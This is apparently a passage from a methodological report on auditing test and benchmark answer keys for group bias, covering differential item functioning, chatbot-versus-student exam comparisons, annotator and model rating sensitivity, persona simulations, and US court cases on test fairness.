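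Comparing people with each other is the most direct test of whether an answer key favors one perspective, because the analyst observes the disagreement itself. With models, the analyst has to infer the disagreement from whatever the models absorbed from text. Matching people on undisputed items, as in Kahan's comparison on evolution, also keeps the suspected keys from determining who counts as competent. The analyst still has to decide, based on what the benchmark is meant to measure, whether the key's convention deserves preference.

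The groups being compared have to suit the item. A factor analysis from the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, linked answers about evolution to religiosity but answers about climate change to left-right politics. Comparing religious with nonreligious people would therefore suit an item about evolution much better than one about climate change.

A group may also miss an item because its members know less about the topic. The table gives invented results for one four-option item under two explanations.

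| Score on undisputed items | First country: keyed answer | Second country, if it teaches another treatment: keyed answer | That other treatment | Second country, if it teaches the topic less: keyed answer | Most popular wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Middle | 70% | 25% | 60% | 45% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 85% | 65% | 15% |

Both explanations produce DIF against the second country's doctors, and the wrong answers again help distinguish them. Doctors with higher ability choose a rival treatment more often and make scattered mistakes less often. An error in a country's textbooks could also make a wrong answer more popular as ability rises, so the analyst still needs an authoritative source that supports the alternative treatment.

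Real comparisons between countries are rarely this clear. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) tested 30 mechanics questions for DIF between 4,750 students in the United States and 1,016 in South Africa. The correct answers follow from Newton's laws, so any DIF probably comes from teaching or language. The study grades the severity of DIF with Cohen's h, a standardized difference between two proportions, calculated from each group's success rate. If these are plain pass rates, h measures impact rather than DIF. Item A in the first section had pass rates of 82% and 66% and no DIF, yet its h would be 0.37, which counts as "moderate" DIF under the study's cutoffs.

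A general difference in knowledge can also cause trouble if the undisputed items are few. Among people with equal matching scores, the groups still differ in true ability by about

(1 − reliability of the matching score) × (difference between the groups' averages)

With a reliability of 0.7 and groups one standard deviation apart, doctors who are supposedly equal differ by 0.3 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is one logit, this difference alone gives an unbiased Rasch item a D-DIF of about −0.7. That is too small to put the item in category B, but it could push a borderline item into that category.

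The National Science Board warned that people who reject a scientific answer because of personal beliefs may also lack understanding more broadly. It also helps here to ask separately which answer specialists would give.

Getting 200 answers from each of two groups on 100 suspected items takes 40,000 answers. If each doctor answers 50 suspected items and 30 undisputed ones, the developer needs 800 doctors. At a minute per item and $100 an hour, their time costs about $107,000. Testing all 1,000 items of a benchmark would cost ten times as much, so it makes sense to use a panel or statistics from models to pick the items first. Some groups are also hard to recruit in sufficient numbers. Maeda and Lu had DIF data on Native American students for only about one in nine of their school test items.

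### Students and chatbots on the same exams

A comparison that needs fewer resources puts people in one group and chatbots in the other. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues did this in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026) to find exam questions on which AI is unusually strong or weak, so that test designers can allow for cheating. They used answers from 931 high school students to 22 multiple-choice chemistry items, and from more than 4,800 people to the 40 quantitative items of a university entrance exam.

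They also gave each exam 20 times to each of six chatbots, one older and one newer from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and treated the 120 runs as "artificial students". They reduced the number of people to ten for every chatbot run. For each item, they matched people and runs by their scores on all the other items. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the chemistry items and 29 of the entrance-exam items. Logistic regression with a minimum effect size flagged ten items on each exam, all of which the Mantel-Haenszel method also flagged.

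To measure false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues built 50 placebo datasets per exam, replacing the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people. Regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry exam, it repeatedly flagged three items on which success was almost unrelated to performance on the rest of the test. They conclude that regression is reliable for items with an item-total correlation of at least 0.2, and that Mantel-Haenszel is too noisy to use alone.

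The placebo counts don't support such a sharp contrast. Across all items and datasets, Mantel-Haenszel gave a false alarm in about 3% of tests, less than the 5% expected at its significance level. Regression gave false alarms about as often in chemistry, but mostly on those three items.

The placebo test also has a more basic flaw, which is that each placebo group was made up of separate people, while the chatbot group was six chatbots counted up to 20 times each. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) calls it a category error to treat repeated draws from one model as independent observations. If runs of the same chatbot correlate at 0.8, the 120 runs provide about as much information as seven independent respondents.

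Suppose 70% of people answer an item without DIF correctly, and a researcher picks six people at random and copies each one's answer 20 times. In 37% of such draws, the copies' success rate will be at least 20 points above or below 70%. With 120 separate people, a gap that large would almost never occur. A placebo test with copied people would therefore show how many flags the clustering alone can produce. Without one, the results describe only these six chatbots, which newer models have since replaced, and the p-values are not evidence about chatbots in general.

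### Opposite directions in the results

The two methods also disagree about which group each item favors.

| Chemistry item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Favored group, Mantel-Haenszel | Favored group, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Chatbots | Students |
| 15 | 78% | 36% | Chatbots | Students |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Students | Chatbots |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Students | Chatbots |

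The same conflict occurs in all 20 items that both methods flagged. In chemistry, the directions can also be checked against the raw scores, which match all ten from regression and contradict all 17 from Mantel-Haenszel.

Matching can reverse a raw gap, but there was little overall difference for it to remove here, since students averaged 71% on the chemistry test and chatbots 76%. It would also be odd for matching to reverse every flagged item under one method and none under the other. A simpler explanation, inferred from the published tables, is reversed coding in the Mantel-Haenszel analysis, with either the two groups or the odds ratio switched. Matching is also complicated by the chatbots' scores, which fell into two clusters, one for the older models and one for the newer. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the conflict as a disagreement between the methods, but they have published their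 code, so someone could check it for reversed coding.

If the coding was reversed, the lists of flagged items and the placebo counts remain valid. Zeinfeld and colleagues also conclude that DIF can reveal a chatbot advantage on items where chatbots have lower raw scores, but their examples, items 6 and 7, come from the Mantel-Haenszel results and would no longer support this conclusion.

Reversal errors are easy to make. In *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026), four of 20 regional analyses came out with the attitude scale reversed, because the statistics don't determine which end is positive. Left uncorrected, the reversal would have looked like "catastrophic item functioning". Analysts can catch many of these errors by comparing the direction of the DIF with the raw scores on the items with the largest gaps.

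Chemistry item 20 is missing from both lists, even though every chatbot and only 55% of students answered it correctly. When nobody in one group gives a wrong answer, the estimated odds ratio becomes zero or infinite, and the software may fail to return a usable result. An audit of answer keys should list such items separately, because a convention shared by everyone in one group would produce the same pattern.

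Two chemistry experts read the items that regression had flagged, knowing which group each item favored. They concluded that chatbots did well where fixed rules apply, as in assigning oxidation states, and avoided common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms. They attributed the chatbots' failures to incomplete diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

Some of these explanations are too flexible. For item 16, the experts credited chatbots with keeping track of a solution through several experimental stages, but for item 14 they blamed the number of steps for the chatbots' difficulty. They also didn't read unflagged items for comparison, so it is unclear whether those contain fewer diagrams or shorter calculations.

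Nothing in the experts' reading suggests that a chemistry key is wrong. The study wasn't designed to find skewed keys, and comparing people with chatbots is a poor way to look for them, because differences in how they read diagrams or in their exposure to the test can easily hide the effect of a convention. Adding models to a comparison between two groups of people would be more useful. If the models and one group choose the keyed answer, while equally competent members of the other group choose a different one, the analyst has found the kind of item that a comparison of models alone would miss.

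### Annotators who apply a label differently

When annotators determine the answer key, analysts can check their judgments for group differences before anyone takes the benchmark. Differential rater functioning occurs when a rater is harsher or more lenient depending on which group the material concerns. Analysts can test for it to see whether annotators of different identities apply a label differently to the same content.

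Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, studied a set of 50,000 social media comments. About 10,000 annotators had rated them on ten questions, such as whether a comment was disrespectful or called for violence. Their model is an extension of the Rasch model:

log odds of rating k instead of k − 1 = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is the comment's hatefulness, and δ is the question's difficulty, which is higher for a question about genocide than for one about disrespect. α is the annotator's severity, which is higher for people reluctant to give high ratings, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching rating k.

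They looked for differential rater functioning in three ways. First, they fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, and calculated the difference between each annotator's two severity estimates. Second, they added a term to the model for each combination of annotator and target group. Third, they used a term for each combination of annotator group and target group.

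The first method covered 4,276 annotators who had rated both comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people. The median Black annotator's odds of giving the higher of two adjacent ratings were 42% higher when a comment targeted Black people than when an equally hateful comment targeted white people, while the median white annotator's odds were 3% lower. Individuals within each group varied widely, and in the second method most annotators' terms were not significantly different from zero. Liberal annotators also leaned more toward high ratings for comments about Black people than conservatives did, and women more than men.

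A lean this large can change an answer key. Suppose a Black annotator gives the higher rating to a comment about white people half the time. If the odds are 42% higher for an equally hateful comment about Black people, the annotator would give that comment the higher rating 59% of the time. A majority of five such annotators would choose the higher rating 66% of the time for the comment about Black people, compared with 50% for the one about white people.

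Sachdeva and colleagues call this difference "sensitivity" because "bias" would imply that annotators depart from a true label, which is a sensible choice when the label is subjective. Like any DIF analysis, the model can detect only relative differences. If annotators of every background rated comments about one group too high, the model would give those comments higher hatefulness scores without detecting the error.

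Language models now do some of this rating. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models rate comments from the same collection and placed them on the scale that human ratings had established. All nine were less severe than the median human, meaning they gave high ratings more readily. They applied the overall label "hate speech" especially freely, but were generally more severe than expected about dehumanization, violence and genocide. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's severity differed significantly from its usual level.

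The target group mattered even more often, in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and they generally had a higher one for comments about gay people. This doesn't show that the models are wrong. If few of the human annotators were Muslim, and people are more sensitive to comments about their own group, the human scale may understate how hateful the comments about Muslims are.

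The order of the questions also affected some models' judgments, though the effect was significant only for the four least capable of the nine. Reversing the order changed GPT-OSS 120B's odds of raising a rating by a factor of 1.84, compared with 1.42 for Black annotators and the target's race. Agreement between models would not reveal these problems. On the violence question, the models agreed well but used the five response options so inconsistently that the steps between them had no clear order. A developer who replaces human annotators with several models could therefore get a consistent answer key that still reflects the models' shared tendencies.

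### Models told to answer as someone else

The cheapest substitute for a human sample is a persona, a prompt that tells a model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old rural woman. In the depression-scale study *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, the gender DIF from personas didn't match the pattern in human responses. Further analysis suggested that sampling variance might explain the item-level differences better than question wording does. An audit that relied on these personas could have flagged the wrong items.

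*The Average Patient* (2026) helps to explain why. It compared 17 models playing patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. On the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale, real people with totals from 15 to 24 answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while the models gave that answer to at most 4.5%. Among those with the same total, real people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients, depending on the questionnaire and the model.

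DIF analysis depends on these differences between people with equal total scores. *The Average Patient* also summarizes a 2026 workshop study by Shen and Han, who found DIF between four models and real respondents on most PHQ-9 items. An analyst could mistake this difference between people and models imitating them for a property of the items.

The models' answers were also less realistic than those of people faking an injury. When researchers asked students to feign an injury for money, the students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same totals. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often as the genuinely injured students.

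The usual remedies (larger models, reasoning and published personas) made chatbots' answers more varied, but still less varied than people's. In simulated interviews, giving the model a real patient's symptom profile restored half to two thirds of the variation, but this requires the human data that simulation was supposed to replace.

Describing the relevant trait in the persona doesn't necessarily help either. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), personas answered questions about using computers and mobile devices. Even when given relevant information, they chose the lowest answer only about 1.3% of the time, less than a tenth of the human rate. A persona who didn't use something tended to answer "not really" where a person would say "not at all". The usual reliability statistic stayed near 0.94, close to the human value, so checking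 it would not have revealed this difference.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with human survey respondents. The models' averaged answers matched the human data less well than any single model's did, because averaging removes the variation between respondents.

The errors also differ between groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that simulated opinions were closest to real ones for Black personas and furthest for white personas. Elaborate biographies can add further bias. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) tested about a million generated personas on more than 500 questions and found substantial bias, which the model-written details amplified. With one type of persona, a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election predicted a Democratic sweep. An analyst comparing simulated conservatives with simulated liberals might therefore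 find DIF caused by the biographies.

Simulated respondents can still help prepare a human study. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models often preserve much of the human order of item difficulty, although this varies widely between subjects and tests. That may be enough to spot items that are far too easy, or to try out the analysis. Before using personas to choose suspected items, a developer should check whether they reproduce the direction and size of DIF on items where the human DIF is known.

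Chatbots playing personas can't replace people in testing the answer key itself. Labeling a persona "doctor trained in Japan" adds only that label to the information the model already has. If that information doesn't include how Japanese practice differs, 200 simulated doctors won't reveal the difference. If it does, the developer can ask the model once which treatment the Japanese guideline recommends, then check the guideline.

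## How courts treated evidence about single items

Three US lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s raised the question of what counts as evidence that a test item is unfair. They concerned IQ tests in Chicago, a licensing exam for insurance agents in Illinois, and a certification test for teachers in Alabama. The Chicago judge read the items himself. The other two cases ended in settlements that limited the gap between Black and white pass rates on each item, without matching test takers on ability.

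### A judge reads the IQ tests

Chicago's public schools used IQ tests to help decide which children to place in separate classes for the "educable mentally handicapped", the official term at the time. Black children made up 62% of the city's pupils but 82% of those classes. In *PASE v. Hannon*, a parents' association and two Black children whom the schools had wrongly placed there argued that the tests were culturally biased. Judge Grady of the federal district court for the Northern District of Illinois heard the case without a jury in 1980.

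The plaintiffs' psychologists testified that Black children scored lower because the tests asked for information that white children encountered more often. The schools' psychologists replied that the tests measured skills children need in class. Grady didn't find any of these experts credible enough to rely on, and he thought some had started from their conclusions. Only one of the plaintiffs' witnesses, the psychologist Robert Williams, seriously tried to show that particular items were biased, and he discussed only a few. Some of the lawyers admitted that they had never read the tests.

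Grady concluded that he had to read the test items himself. He went through two versions of the Wechsler test for children and the Stanford-Binet test, and described the items in his opinion, many with the answers that earned credit. He was wary of judging a test by examples, because Williams had picked the items that best supported his case. Grady also set aside complaints that applied equally to all children. For instance, Williams had objected that knowing the height of the average American man has little to do with intelligence, but that objection doesn't explain why the question would be harder for a Black child.

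Grady found eight Wechsler items and one Stanford-Binet item biased, or suspect enough that schools shouldn't use them. Some of the items had problems in their scoring keys. One asked what a stomach does, and the accepted answers were about holding or digesting food. Williams testified that many Black children answer "It growls", because many come from poor families and don't have enough to eat. That answer is true, and the question doesn't ask for the stomach's function. Another item asked what to do if the grocer has no bread left. A school psychologist testified that when a child said he would go home, the psychologist would ask "Then what?", and the child might explain that his mother would send him to another store. The Stanford-Binet item asked which of two pictured people was "prettier".

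Grady nevertheless upheld the tests as Chicago used them. He gave several reasons why nine items were very unlikely to put a child in the wrong class:

- A Wechsler subtest continues until the child misses several items in a row, so one miss costs little.
- The psychologist writes down each answer and can take its meaning into account.
- Teachers, parents and other professionals also take part in the decision. Among evaluated children with IQs from 55 to 59, only 54% ended up in the special classes.

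In the lawsuit, the two children's own expert attributed their low scores to learning disabilities and didn't name any item that they had missed because of cultural bias.

These safeguards make the ruling more reasonable, but Grady never estimated how many IQ points a child could lose because of the nine items. The protection also depended on the examiner, because the Wechsler manual allowed credit for answers as good as the listed ones but also warned examiners to follow the procedure strictly. One child might get credit for "It growls" and another might not.

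A more general weakness of Grady's method is that he judged the items by reading them. Plake's comparison, published the same year, found little agreement between reviewers' choices and the results of a statistical method. Grady had little data to consult. By his account, no one had extensively studied how Black and white children compared on all the items, although the few researchers who had looked agreed that Black children's average score was lower on every one.

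The plaintiffs saw that pattern as evidence of bias. Grady replied that all 328 items of the revised Wechsler test could hardly be biased by accident. This is one of his weaker arguments because it treats the items as separate chances to avoid bias. A single cause, such as unease with an unfamiliar examiner, could lower scores on all of them. Grady's preferred explanation, that poverty limits early learning, also has one cause affecting every item. He also noted that 15% to 20% of Black test takers scored above the white average, but scores can vary widely within a group even when a test is biased against it. The raw gaps were compatible with both bias and poverty, and a DIF analysis can't detect a bias that all the items share.

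### The opposite result in California

A year earlier, in *Larry P. v. Riles*, Judge Robert Peckham of the federal court in San Francisco had held that the same tests were culturally biased against Black children. Several of the same experts testified in both cases, and Peckham, unlike Grady, found them persuasive.

Grady complained that Peckham's long opinion discussed specific items on only one page. On that page, Peckham found bias in the Wechsler item about what to do when a much smaller child starts a fight. He added that questions such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* might also be biased, and that pictures of mostly white people in middle-class situations might put Black children at a disadvantage. But Peckham also wrote that the tests' cultural bias was "hardly disputed in this litigation". He spent most of the opinion on the legal consequences, and if the parties barely contested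 the bias, he had less reason to examine the items.

The two rulings are a poor test of whether reading items works better than listening to experts, because the judges worked from different records and placed the burden of proof differently. Neither judge had an item-by-item comparison of equally able Black and white children.

### The Golden Rule lawsuit

Illinois began using an ETS exam to license insurance agents in late 1975. In mid-1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the exam sued ETS and the head of the state's insurance department, alleging that the exam discriminated against Black candidates. According to Shapiro and colleagues, the plaintiffs also alleged that the exam asked about obscure technicalities a beginner doesn't need, and that experienced, competent agents would give different answers to many of the questions. This last claim is close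 to the first condition for a perspective-favoring key, that competent respondents give more than one answer.

A trial court dismissed the suit in 1978 because ETS had changed the exam, and dismissed an amended version in 1979. An Illinois appellate court revived the suit in 1980. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reports that one main holding was that ETS could face constitutional and civil rights claims because it played a central part in state licensing. The other was that the plaintiffs could sue for discrimination if they could show that ETS knew its tests had a racially unequal effect and did nothing about it. The court let the plaintiffs try to prove their claims about the exam's content, though it doubted that they could.

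The parties settled in November 1984, before a trial, so no court decided whether any question was biased or had more than one defensible answer. A settlement binds the parties and sets no precedent. The 1980 decision established only that the suit could go forward.

### The percentage-difference rule

The settlement told ETS how to choose questions for new versions of the Illinois exam. Within each content area, ETS had to follow these steps:

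1. Put a question in the preferred group if at least 40% of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates answer it correctly, and if the Black and white rates differ by no more than 15 percentage points.
2. Rank the questions in each group by the size of the gap, whichever race it favors.
3. Use the preferred questions first, starting with the smallest gap, and turn to the others only when the preferred ones run out.

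A question failed only if it missed the limits by a statistically significant amount, so the limits were looser in practice. With 1,000 candidates, a question that 37% answered correctly could still meet the 40% minimum. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that the 15-point limit was in effect about 20 points if 100 of the 1,000 candidates were Black, but the calculation that gives 37% for the minimum gives about 24 points for this limit.

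ETS also had to try out new questions before counting them and to publish the results for every question by race. Until then, neither ETS nor the state had collected the Illinois results by race, and the plaintiffs had estimated pass rates from the photographs on license applications. In 1985, the first year with full figures, 83% of white and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. For accident and health insurance, the rates were 74% and 41%.

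Golden Rule called the agreement "precedent-setting" and expected ETS to revise its other tests or face similar lawsuits. David White, who directed a project on cultural bias in law school admissions testing, praised it as an objective way to eliminate biased items. An ETS spokeswoman said it had "zero legal significance" because it was an out-of-court settlement about a single occupational test. ETS's general counsel called it an "unwarranted inferential leap" to conclude from unequal performance that a test is biased, and said the great majority of the existing questions already met the new standard. ETS paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

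### What the rule does to sound items

Item A in the first section, which had a 16-point gap and no DIF, is just over the 15-point limit. It would usually pass anyway with the allowance for sampling error, because each group would need about 14,000 people for a 16-point gap to be significantly larger than 15. But ETS would still have to use item B, which has DIF but no overall gap, before item A.

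The rule can also favor items that measure poorly. Suppose the focal group's average ability is half a standard deviation below the reference group's, and all the items follow the two-parameter IRT model with no DIF. The table gives the expected pass rates for four such items, where *a* is discrimination and *b* is difficulty.

| Item without DIF | Reference group correct | Focal group correct | Gap in points |
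|---|---|---|---|
| Separates strong from weak candidates well (a = 2, b = −1) | 77.5% | 64.8% | 12.7 |
| Separates them moderately well (a = 1, b = −1) | 69.7% | 60.2% | 9.5 |
| Very easy (a = 1, b = −3) | 93.1% | 89.5% | 3.6 |
| Hardly separates them at all (a = 0.3, b = −1) | 57.3% | 53.7% | 3.6 |

Under the rule, a developer would choose the last two items first and the best item last. A test built mostly from items like the last two would have smaller gaps, but it would also measure knowledge of the subject less well. The 40% minimum excludes very hard items but not very easy or uninformative ones.

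### Criticism and defense

Robert Linn and Fritz Drasgow criticized the settlement in a 1987 article on its implications for test construction. Shapiro and colleagues answer that Linn and Drasgow assume a difference in underlying ability between Black and white candidates that nobody can demonstrate. They have a point, because an exam that may be biased can't prove that the groups differ in ability. But the table requires only that the groups differ in how much they know about insurance, and schooling or preparation could cause that. Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts explain the gap this way.

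Another critic argued that the rule would distort the balance of subjects on an exam. This objection is weaker, since ETS applied the rule separately within each content area. The 50 questions in the general part of the life insurance exam covered 18 major areas. But this meant ETS needed a large supply of questions in every area to have much choice.

ETS researchers also tested the approach directly by building two experimental sections of the Graduate Record Examination, choosing items to manipulate the Black-white score difference. Shapiro and colleagues report that selecting items with small gaps reduced the difference, and that with a large enough pool of items, the new sections could match ordinary ones in content and average difficulty. However, the spread of difficulty changed, as one would expect if many items with small gaps are very easy or very hard. The ETS researchers thought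 this might be controllable, but their overall conclusions about the method were somewhat negative.

The Illinois exams provide evidence from actual use. In 1986 ETS gave both old and new versions of the life insurance exam.

| General part of the life insurance exam, 1986 | Average Black-white gap per question | Average item-total correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Six older versions | 8.5 to 13.3 points | 0.46 |
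| Two versions from the first pool under the settlement | 9.9 and 10.0 points | 0.45 |
| Version 10, from a later pool | 6.8 points | 0.44 |

The gaps on the first two new versions were well within the range of the older ones. The gap was clearly smaller on version 10, but only 105 Black candidates took it. The item-total correlations barely fell, so the questions still distinguished strong candidates from weak ones about as well as before. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that the settlement did not harm the exam's quality, and say that ETS agreed.

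That conclusion holds for the exam as ETS built it. But ETS applied its usual criteria first, including minimum item-total correlations, and only then used the settlement's ranking. Those minimums would have excluded the worst item in the earlier table. The Illinois results therefore support using small gaps to choose among items that have already passed other checks, but they don't show what would happen if a test developer chose items by gap before applying those checks.

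Shapiro and colleagues also compared pass rates in 1985, before the new versions of the exam, with those in 1987. They used the Mantel-Haenszel method and matched candidates by level of education. The Black pass rate rose by 4.5 standard errors, far more than chance would explain, while the white rate didn't change significantly. But different people took the exam in the two years, so better preparation among Black candidates could account for some of the rise.

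The rule's defenders mainly argue that it makes no claim about bias. If two questions test the same material equally well, they say, fairness requires using the one with the smaller racial gap, whatever causes the gap. This is a good argument for a tie-breaking rule. The rule also avoids the relativity problem, because it doesn't use the test's own total score to decide who is equally able. But it is hard to know that two questions are equally good, since a small gap can itself be a sign of a weak question.

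The defense also concedes that the rule can't identify a biased item, let alone a faulty answer key. Some of the settlement's supporters had claimed more for the rule in 1984. White, for example, spoke of eliminating biased items.

By 1987 ETS president Gregory Anrig had said that he "made a mistake" in approving the settlement. One reason was that ETS hadn't expected anyone to extend the procedure to other exams and states, but legislators had since introduced bills to do so in Wisconsin, Massachusetts and California. That year ETS began using DIF statistics on its insurance exams outside Illinois and on its teacher tests. Shapiro and colleagues objected that a DIF flag only sends a question to reviewers, who have no clear standard for deciding what to do with it. The percentage-difference rule was easier for outsiders to check, but only because it didn't require anyone to judge whether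 the cause of a difference was relevant to the exam, as ETS's reviewers had to.

### Alabama's stricter version

Alabama adopted a stricter form of the rule. According to Education Week's *Highlights of Allen v. Alabama State Board of Education* (2004), the state began testing new teachers in the summer of 1981, and opponents sued that December, alleging racial bias. The two sides settled in 1985. The state school board then tried to back out, but an appeals court held it to the agreement, which took effect in 1987 as a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce.

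| | Illinois settlement | Alabama decree |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Gap of up to 15 points and at least 40% correct | Gap of up to 5 points |
| Second choice | All other questions, smallest gap first | Gap of more than 5 and up to 10 points |
| Last resort | None | Gap of more than 10 and up to 15 points, normally for at most 10% of the questions |
| Prohibited because of the gap | None | Gap of more than 15 points |
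| Allowance for sampling error | Yes | None |

Under the Alabama decree, item A could never count toward a teacher's score. The most informative item in the earlier table, with a gap of 12.7 points, could be used only as a last resort. Chance would also matter more. If 200 people from each group tried a question that 70% of both groups can answer, the observed gap would exceed five points more than a quarter of the time, which would remove the question from the first band.

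Alabama never built a test with the bands, so nobody found out how well they would work. The board suspended its efforts in 1988 and certified teachers without an exam for years. When a 1995 state law called for a new test, the board asked the trial court to cancel the decree. The court refused because the board hadn't made a good-faith effort to develop a suitable test or even to learn whether one was possible.

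The board appealed, arguing among other things that choosing questions by race violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Barkett (1999) rejected this argument in the appeals court's opinion, *Allen v. Alabama State Board of Education*. Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard, when a government treats people unequally because of race. Barkett reasoned that the decree didn't do this, since all candidates would take the same exam and need the same passing grade. The board had to consider race only when choosing the questions. She added that applying strict scrutiny to that choice would endanger the federal law that requires employers to avoid unjustified racial effects in hiring.

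This ruling is no longer a precedent. The board asked for a rehearing, and the parties negotiated a new agreement while the request was pending. At their joint request, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit withdrew the opinion in a brief order of June 30, 2000 (*Allen v. Alabama State Board of Education*). The judges didn't say Barkett's reasoning was wrong, and a later court could still find it persuasive, but the equal protection question became open again in that circuit.

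### From fixed limits to bias studies

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates the amended decree to January 5, 2000, almost six months before the appeals court withdrew its opinion. Thompson (2000), in *Allen v. Alabama State Board of Education*, relied partly on Barkett's ruling when approving the amended decree. The judge also noted that the state no longer had to use the bands. The decree still included them, but Alabama could avoid using them by adopting a test of basic skills in reading, writing and mathematics.

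For the basic skills test, the decree required studies of bias in the items and in the test as a whole, but it set no limit on the racial gap in any question. The studies had to include both statistical evidence and a review by about eight Black educators from Alabama. All the parties could nominate reviewers, and the state's nominees could fill no more than half the places if the other side put forward enough people. The state could use the test publisher's existing statistical results, but it couldn't skip the educators' review.

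The decree's paragraph on these studies specifies neither a statistical method nor a cutoff for removing an item. A DIF analysis would be an obvious choice for the statistical part. Its results would go to a committee of three testing experts, who would weigh them with the educators' findings and other evidence about the test and then advise the state. A flag would therefore be evidence for the committee to consider, whereas under the bands a large enough gap automatically excluded a question.

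The new agreement also reduced the effect a single question could have on a candidate's career. Someone who scored below the passing mark could still qualify through a combination of test score and college grades, or by completing a remedial course, provided the grades were high enough. Grady had relied on similar protections in Chicago, where the IQ score was only one part of the decision.

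## How courts judged whether a test was valid

The Illinois settlement and the Alabama decree regulated how individual questions were chosen. Most US lawsuits over tests have instead been about validity, meaning whether the scores justify the decisions based on them. For example, a teacher who fails a certification test can ask a court whether her score shows that she isn't competent to teach.

### The order of proof

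The Duke Power Company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and both excluded Black workers more often than white workers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that began disparate-impact liability, the Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court held that good intentions didn't excuse the requirements.

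In 1991 Congress wrote the order of proof into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice, such as a test, causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
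3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The second step was easier for employers between 1989 and 1991. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer only needed to produce some evidence of a justification, and the plaintiff then had to prove it wrong. The 1991 law made employers prove the justification.

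In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court found an employer's validity study inadequate. Shortly before the trial, the company had hired a psychologist to compare employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings. Scores correlated with rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others, and the supervisors had ranked employees by a vague standard. The study also covered only experienced white workers, while the people who had to pass the tests were mostly young, inexperienced applicants, many of them not white.

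Plaintiffs who rely on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection have a harder task, because they have to prove a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal results alone aren't enough, even though Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. This requirement matters most outside employment, since Title VII doesn't cover a test that students must pass to graduate.

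### Measuring impact and validity

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines are best known for the four-fifths rule of thumb, under which the EEOC generally treats a group's pass rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate.

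Suppose 82% of white and 66% of Black applicants pass a test, the same rates as for item A in the first section. The ratio is 66/82, or 80.5%, so the test just satisfies the rule. With 200 applicants in each group, however, the gap is about 3.6 standard errors, and courts have treated differences of more than two or three as significant. In a small sample, a test can fail the rule because of a difference that chance could easily produce. If seven of ten white applicants and five of ten Black applicants pass, for example, the ratio is only 71%. Courts therefore often look at both the ratio and whether the difference is statistically significant.

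Neither calculation matches people on ability. That is acceptable at the first step, which establishes only that the test excludes one group more often. The reason for the difference matters at the second step, where the Guidelines recognize three kinds of evidence. The last column gives the Office of Legal Counsel's count of the documentation requirements the Guidelines call essential.

| Kind of validity | What the evidence must show | Essential requirements |
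|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict, or are significantly correlated with, important parts of the work | 34 |
| Content | The test's content represents important parts of the job | 19 |
| Construct | The test measures characteristics that matter for doing the job well | 25 |

Shapiro and colleagues write that in practice the testing industry used only content validity. They consider this insufficient, because a test can cover the right material and still underestimate how well one group does the job. The Guidelines call a test unfair if one group typically scores lower and the difference doesn't show up in job performance. But under the professional standards of the time, developers were expected to investigate this only if they had reason to suspect it and a study was feasible.

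### The Alabama teacher test

Alice Richardson taught for three years in Lamar County, Alabama. The school board didn't renew her contract because she had no permanent certificate. She had failed the subject exams of the state's teacher test, the same test that had led to the *Allen* settlement. In *Richardson v. Lamar County Bd. of Educ.* (1989), Judge Myron Thompson of the federal district court in Alabama found no intentional discrimination, but he ruled that the exams were invalid and had an unlawful disparate impact.

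| Exam, first attempts from 1981 to 1985 | Black candidates who passed | White candidates who passed | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early childhood education | 127 of 310 (41.0%) | 2,374 of 2,607 (91.1%) | 45% |
| Elementary education | 246 of 496 (49.6%) | 3,885 of 4,144 (93.8%) | 53% |

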